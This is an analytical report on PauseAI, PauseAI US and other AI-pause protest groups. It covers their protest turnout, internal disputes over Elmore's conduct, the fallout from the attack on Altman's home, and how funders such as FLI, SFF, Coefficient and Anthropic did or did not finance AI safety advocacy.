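Another reason for caution is the small size of the protests. Only a handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest in 2023. In February 2026 about 300 marched through London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta, in what da Rui and Fournes call the largest AI safety protest to date. The protests have grown, but 300 people is a small crowd for a movement that wants a world treaty, and PauseAI organised the march jointly with groups concerned about AI's present-day harms. Da Rui and Fournes reply that politicians look at commitment and unity as well as numbers. They report about 200 applications to volunteer each month.

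A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, was puzzled that people in France did not seem to want to be associated with PauseAI, even though CeSIA's polling suggested that they wanted AI development to slow down or pause. A statement on superintelligence from FLI had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. PauseAI replied that FLI had spent $17 million in 2024 alone, and that scientists such as Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI's campaigns to protect their position in the middle ground. The money probably explains much of the difference in reach, but the scientists' caution suggests that being seen with protesters has drawbacks even for people who share their fears.

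The worry about drift is that a movement against dangerous AI will turn into a movement against AI in general. PauseAI's own volunteers take this seriously. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. A supporter who attended the London march complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. The supporter also disputed da Rui and Fournes's claim that people worried about present harms had come to support a pause during the assembly after the march. According to the supporter, the organisers had agreed on that demand in advance, and people at each table had only listed their concerns.

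PauseAI tries to prevent drift by having national chapters sign up to a common charter and code of conduct, and the central organisation can revoke their right to use the PauseAI name. These rules can stop a chapter from changing the official demand, but they have little influence over what new members care about. PauseAI has also chosen to recruit through fears about jobs, in a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which makes drift harder to prevent. The campaigners' best argument is that public anger about AI is growing anyway, and that others will organise it around a different issue if PauseAI does not organise it around catastrophic risk.

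On balance, the most reasonable ground for a funder to hesitate is the weak evidence that advocacy and protest work. PauseAI could not count how many people took part in its letter-writing until it launched an online tool in 2026. It can now report thousands of emails, but those don't show that any votes changed. Its most promising example is a suggestion that Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who steered the AI Act through Parliament, made in connection with the Brussels conference. He suggested extending the Act's code of practice to allow restrictions on development beyond certain capability thresholds. This was only a suggestion, and a conference attended by eight MEPs is closer to insider lobbying than to protest.

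The commenter from CeSIA pointed out that the American government had banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible public pressure. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without a constituency behind them, but replied that one executive can undo another's overnight decision just as quickly, and that a lasting international pause would need firmer support. Even a donor who believes in protest may have a good reason not to fund a particular protest group. Another reader thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated, mainly because PauseAI Global does not operate in the United States or China. He guessed that campaigning in Australia was about a third as likely to produce a treaty as campaigning in America. An Australian volunteer answered that he could not reach American policymakers, and that allied governments could push both countries towards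 an agreement.

### After the attack on Altman's home

After the attempted firebombing in April 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows both PauseAI and Stop AI, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk could radicalise "young, anxious followers" even if nobody called for violence. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urged activists to grasp how soon extinction might come. Elmore replied that her group vets its volunteers and prohibits violence, and that the suspect's involvement was limited to the public chat server, which PauseAI US does not use for organising.

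The suspect had also visited Stop AI's online forum, where he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. According to Stop AI, he stopped posting when he was told that it would. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's leaders, argued that peaceful organising matters more after such an attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Both she and Weiss-Blatt describe a plausible mechanism, but one case is not enough to tell which effect is larger. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping groups that want regulation together with groups that want to destroy technology by force.

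Weiss-Blatt's argument also applies to much more than protest. She blamed warnings of imminent extinction, such as those of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A funder who agreed with her would have to stop paying for alarming books and videos as well as marches. Still, mere association with violence can frighten donors off. Da Rui and Fournes say that such a link could be "catastrophic" for PauseAI if it did not act quickly, and they promise to disown anyone who advocates violence. But the attack came too late to explain a refusal in 2023.

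### Disputes over conduct

Some objections concern Elmore herself. In February 2024 PauseAI US held a protest at OpenAI, which had recently changed its usage policy and taken on work for the Pentagon. Elmore's press release mistakenly said that OpenAI had changed its charter. That would have been much more serious, because the charter sets out the company's founding principles. She wrote afterwards that she had confused the two terms, corrected the materials she could find and told the protesters' group chat.

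Mikhail Samin, who had attended, did not think this was enough. By Elmore's account, he sent her a draft that accused her of misleading people and called for the effective altruism community to create "mechanisms" against such unilateral action. She told him that he was free to publish it, and that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and did not need the community's approval. Her mistake in the press release looks honest, but it is the kind that Levin had said he was nervous about.

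The more recent dispute is about how Elmore treats potential allies. In the discussion under da Rui and Fournes's 2026 appeal, Dave Kasten, who works in AI policy, objected to what he called her "highly-personal attacks" on X. He said she had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, and had compared him to a supporter of slavery. He said she had also attacked others, including the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Amanda Askell of Anthropic. Kasten did not think donors could treat Elmore's posts as private opinions, because she had said they represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to express.

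Kasten objected to Elmore's behaviour and said he would never give PauseAI US his own money while she was associated with it. He also would not give to PauseAI Global while it kept the shared name and played down how closely the two groups were linked at the start. But he had recently told other people that PauseAI US was a sensible choice for donors with different priorities.

Alvaro Cuba, PauseAI US's development director, defended Elmore. He said the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet with congressional offices in their home districts, not Elmore's posts. But he agreed with her that it is wrong to take a job at an AI company, in sales or design as much as in research, and he thought people who do so hear too little criticism. Another reader called this a deflection, because Kasten did not work for an AI company and had complained about personal attacks. A prospective donor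 read Elmore's posts and concluded that having someone like her around was probably good on balance.

A funder who had read that thread could turn down PauseAI US for reasons unrelated to its view of protest. It could think marches are useful but Elmore is too abrasive to lead them, or admire her but doubt that the group could measure its results. It might also have private information. When Muehlhauser discussed funding gaps again in 2026, in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he declined to comment on specific groups but said that private information made him pessimistic about some organisations SFF had funded.

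There are also very few groups to compare. In the United States, a funder that wanted to support organised protest for a pause had little choice besides PauseAI US, since Stop AI broke the law. A funder's record would therefore look almost the same whether it disliked Elmore or disliked protest. This makes it hard for critics to prove that a funder is hostile to protest, since a hostile funder could easily conceal its motive by complaining about one person's manners.

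Muehlhauser said in 2026 that his team increasingly does "active grantmaking", in which staff identify a gap in the field, outline an organisation that could fill it and then recruit a founder. This suggests one way to tell whether a funder objects to protest itself or only to the people running it. A funder that valued protest but disliked its current organisers could look for another organiser instead of waiting for a better application.

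## Who paid for the campaigns, and what changed after 2023

PauseAI US started on gifts from individuals. Donors from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, gave Elmore between about $400 and $10,000 each, which allowed her to quit her job. She had no charity yet, so only people who didn't need a tax deduction could give. She also received a personal grant from the Lightspeed programme. In 2024 she described PauseAI US as a political organisation "excluded from many common charitable funding sources". American law lets charitable funders pay for most of what the group does, so much of that exclusion was probably the funders' own policy.

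SFF next gave PauseAI US several speculation grants, but it gave the group nothing in its main 2024 round, which surprised Elmore. SFF had not run short of money, since it gave away more than its target that year. Perhaps the people behind the speculation grants thought the group was worth risking a small grant on, and the recommenders who compared it with every other applicant preferred the others. SFF can't have been rejecting protest groups on principle at that point, because it had just funded one. Elmore had done little fundraising before the refusal and now needed donors quickly.

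In late 2024, PauseAI US raised $100,000 from twelve donations on Manifund. Colbourn gave $90,000 of that in bitcoin, and a single gift of $5,000 made up half of the rest. The group said the money would cover more than a third of its 2025 spending, but it later increased its expected spending for that year to about $440,000, which reduced the share to less than a quarter. Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI* gives the group's 2024 revenue, from its tax return, as $288,319, so Colbourn supplied nearly a third of that year's income. Elmore later said that her group did not depend on one or two sources, but in late 2024 it would have been in serious trouble without Colbourn.

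PauseAI US closed the Manifund appeal once it had its own charitable status and could take donations directly. Although it is short of funders, it has since stopped working with Manifund altogether, in protest at what it says was the hiring of Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX.

The largest single grant to PauseAI US on public record is $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's *PauseAI US* (2026), published on 12 May 2026, describes the grant as funding for spreading the message that nobody should build powerful AI before people know how to make it safe. That amounts to a pause, though the listing doesn't use the word. Elmore had already named FLI as a funder the previous winter, so either FLI paid the money before announcing it or there was also an earlier grant. The sum is nearly half of what PauseAI US expected to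 spend in 2025 and a fifth of what it hoped to raise in 2026.

### PauseAI Global and its chapters

PauseAI Global has depended more heavily on FLI. It reports €715,000 in donations up to December 2025 on its funding page. FLI gave €422,961 of this, or 59%. Colbourn gave about €95,000, not counting the bitcoin he gave the American group, and SFF gave €9,463, a little over 1%.

| Group | Period | Amount | Known sources |
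|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | To December 2025 | €715,000 received | FLI €422,961; Colbourn about €95,000; SFF €9,463 |
| PauseAI US | 2024 | $288,319 received | Manifund appeal $100,000, including Colbourn's $90,000; SFF speculation grants |
| PauseAI US | 2025 | About $440,000 in expected spending | FLI and SFF among others |
| PauseAI US | 2026 | $1 million sought | FLI $200,000, published in May |

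FLI's money let PauseAI recruit paid staff. According to Elmore, PauseAI had no full-time employees in late 2024, and Meindertsma was running it alongside a company. In a September 2025 newsletter, PauseAI announced FLI's support and advertised four paid posts: a policy director, a community manager, and leaders for the British and French chapters. In the same newsletter, PauseAI expressed "a huge amount of respect" for three people on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though it said it was not behind the strikes. PauseAI would probably not have written that in the issue announcing the grant if FLI had wanted it to avoid confrontational protest.

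PauseAI's income is hard to reconcile with its stated spending. The €715,000 was worth more than $800,000 at late-2025 exchange rates, yet da Rui and Fournes wrote in June 2026 that PauseAI had run on less than $600,000 since 2023. Some of the difference was money still in the bank, but they expected that to last only four more months. Perhaps the lower figure leaves out money passed on to national chapters. The group's first accounts, covering February 2024 to December 2025, should settle this. In its *Legal Information*, PauseAI promises an annual report within six months of the end of that period.

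PauseAI UK also had money troubles. It relied on PauseAI Global, which could fund it only until the end of June 2026. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the chapter had buried this news and asked whether it now had a month to raise £25,000. In its appeal on Manifund, PauseAI UK reported receiving about £13,000 from individuals over two months. By contrast, Da Rui and Fournes call PauseAI France their first self-sustaining chapter, with more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll.

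Small donations have not come close to replacing FLI's funding. In December 2025 PauseAI asked for €21,000 to pay volunteers stipends of €175 a month, enough for ten people for a year. Its donation page showed 46 gifts worth €10,608, about half the goal.

### When the money was due to run out

Da Rui and Fournes expected PauseAI's money to run out in October 2026. They needed $300,000 a year to keep the executive team and two conferences going. With about $1 million a year they could hire more organisers, start chapters in Asia and employ a fundraiser, so that PauseAI would never again be "one grant away from closing". With $3.5 million they could also run paid campaigns, which PauseAI had never been able to afford.

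PauseAI was still active after October. About 1,000 people came to its 21 November rally for a moratorium, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), more than three times as many as marched in London in February. It is unclear whether anyone filled the funding gap. A rally depends more on volunteers than on paid staff, so the turnout doesn't show that PauseAI could still pay its employees.

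A possible explanation for its difficulties emerged later in 2026, when PauseAI publicly broke with the leadership of PauseAI US. A commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* wrote that SFF had blocked all funding for advocacy. The commenter said SFF had also blocked anything resembling a call for violence, defined so broadly that it included jokes in which a fictional character called for violence. The commenter added that SFF had more or less told PauseAI that it could not get money for that reason.

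If the commenter is right, SFF turned down a whole category of work, as critics accuse Open Philanthropy of doing. SFF, the best counterexample to Elmore's theory, would also have changed its policy, since it had earlier funded both groups. But the claim comes from one commenter, and SFF does not appear to have confirmed it. A ban on anything that sounds violent could also come from fear of scandal rather than a wish to protect AI companies.

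The same commenter guessed that PauseAI had become paranoid about upsetting big funders and their political allies, who were angry with it largely because of PauseAI US. PauseAI said it made the break because attacking people's character conflicted with its commitment to nonviolence. Both explanations could be true. If the guess is correct, PauseAI changed its behaviour because of what it thought donors wanted, which would be a quiet kind of discouragement. But it gave up its association with Elmore's leadership and kept its demand for a pause. Another commenter thought the break might finally drive away donors to PauseAI US, which would make PauseAI's decision a cause of the American group's money problems.

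### The missing Coefficient grant

No grant from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient to PauseAI or PauseAI US is publicly known, but public grant records have large gaps. Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a profile compiled from tax filings, shows only one grant to PauseAI US, the $100,000 that came through Manifund. It omits SFF's speculation grants and FLI's $200,000, so it could easily omit others.

Grants also pass through intermediaries, so the name on a grant is not always that of the original donor. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that its tables may count some money twice, because one funder gives to another organisation or makes its grants through Manifund. Still, a large direct grant from Coefficient would have been hard to miss, because PauseAI publishes its main donors and Elmore would have had much less reason to complain. Coefficient probably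 made no such grant, though this doesn't show whether PauseAI Global ever applied for one.

Coefficient's support for research is much easier to find. One recipient is Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Its *Funders* lists a grant of $22,732,096 from Coefficient in October 2026, the month PauseAI expected to run out of money. The grant was about 38 times the $600,000 on which PauseAI says it ran for three years. Coefficient had also given Epoch $600,000 in July for computing alone.

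These numbers are striking but poor evidence of bias. They compare one funder's grant to Epoch with PauseAI's total spending from all funding sources. The ratio drops below thirty if PauseAI's reported income is used instead. Epoch also had a long relationship with Coefficient, which had given it $8.5 million in April 2025, and funders often give more to groups they already know. Epoch's work requires researchers and expensive computing, while PauseAI relies mostly on volunteers. Even PauseAI's most ambitious plan called for only $3.5 million a year, so an enthusiastic donor would still have given it far less than Epoch received.

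A funder could have made the Epoch grant either to protect AI companies or because it valued research. A more revealing test would compare how Coefficient treated two small advocacy groups with similar records, only one of which organised protests.

PauseAI's $1 million plan would have cost less than 5% of the Epoch grant, or about 0.1% of the $1 billion that Coefficient expected to direct to AI work in 2026, so a shortage of money can't explain why Coefficient didn't fund it. If PauseAI Global never applied, though, Coefficient may never have made a decision about funding it.

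### Communication and elections

Funding for public communication about AI has grown since 2024, though it is hard to say by how much. Coefficient now considers communications a promising area for donors, and it is the main funder of the newsletter Transformer. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation to a group fighting AI regulation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. They add that Transformer's reporting reportedly helped cause the backlash, but they write for Transformer and so have some interest in saying so.

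A funder trying to protect AI companies in general would be unlikely to support such reporting, but one trying to protect Anthropic might, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival. However, Transformer also printed Elmore's accusation that Open Philanthropy served Anthropic's interests. Coefficient's money therefore helped spread the accusation against it, which is hard to reconcile with a strict policy of shielding Anthropic from criticism.

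Election spending has changed far more. In the United States, a super PAC (political action committee) may raise unlimited sums to influence elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. In 2025 a super PAC called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Ron Conway to discourage AI regulation. Supporters of regulation responded with money of their own. One group, Public First Action, says it has raised $80 million, and Axios reported that $20 million of this came in the ten days before 30 June (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

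By October, Leading the Future was reporting no new donations for the previous quarter, while its opponents were still spending. Hashim and Irwin report that Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California politician who has long worked on AI safety. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Some of the safety side's money came from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

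Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, half in February 2026 and half in July. Anthropic (2026) said the group could use this money only for public education and policy work, not to influence the election of any candidate. So the largest known gift for public campaigning on AI safety came from an AI company. Public First Action wants "sensible AI safeguards", which Anthropic also says it wants. A pause would stop Anthropic from developing its most advanced models, so it has an obvious reason not to fund a campaign for one.

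We can infer little about Coefficient or Good Ventures from this surge, because American charities and private foundations may not take part in election campaigns. The money for candidates had to come from individuals and companies. The surge does show that many people close to AI safety no longer think public politics is too risky to take part in. But they have mostly supported candidates and regulation, which does little to help a group trying to organise volunteers for a global treaty.

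### Grassroots money

Grassroots groups have more money than they did in 2023, but the increase is small compared with the election budgets. PauseAI US expected to spend about 50% more in 2025 than it had received in 2024. PauseAI Global went from two contractors to a paid executive team. FLI funded much of this growth, and neither group has a donor of similar size to replace it.

In late November 2026 Gates still thought grassroots advocacy, along with communications advocacy, was arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety for its urgency and potential. This is a former organiser's opinion, but it fits both PauseAI groups' accounts, and Gates could take two years of new funding into account. Gates also thought new money would be most useful within weeks rather than months, because donors need time to move it and groups need time to use it. A grant that arrives after an organisation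 has lost its staff may achieve much less than the same grant a few months earlier.

Protest about AI no longer depends entirely on AI safety donors. Mills reports that Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull The Plug UK led hundreds of people through London on 5 December 2026 to demand AI regulation and a halt to the expansion of data centres. Extinction Rebellion is a climate movement with its own supporters. The protests will probably continue even if the established AI safety funders don't support them, but more of them may be about electricity and jobs than about extinction.

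The next large source of money is the staff of AI companies, especially since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. Chen treated these employees as important funders in a set of questions written the month before. Chen also worried that the field might lose much of its funding if the value of AI companies crashed. Donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares have a financial reason not to fund a campaign for a pause, because its success would probably make those shares worth much less. Some may still give to such a campaign, since some employees have paid for election campaigns in favour of regulating their own employers.

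There is no sign yet that money from the listing has reached PauseAI, PauseAI US or any other protest group. It is too early to conclude much from this, because employees of newly listed companies often have to wait months before they can sell their shares. One prospective donor, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's appeal, was looking for causes that would not soon receive a lot of Anthropic money. He thought PauseAI US might be an especially good choice because of Elmore's attacks on people who work for Anthropic.
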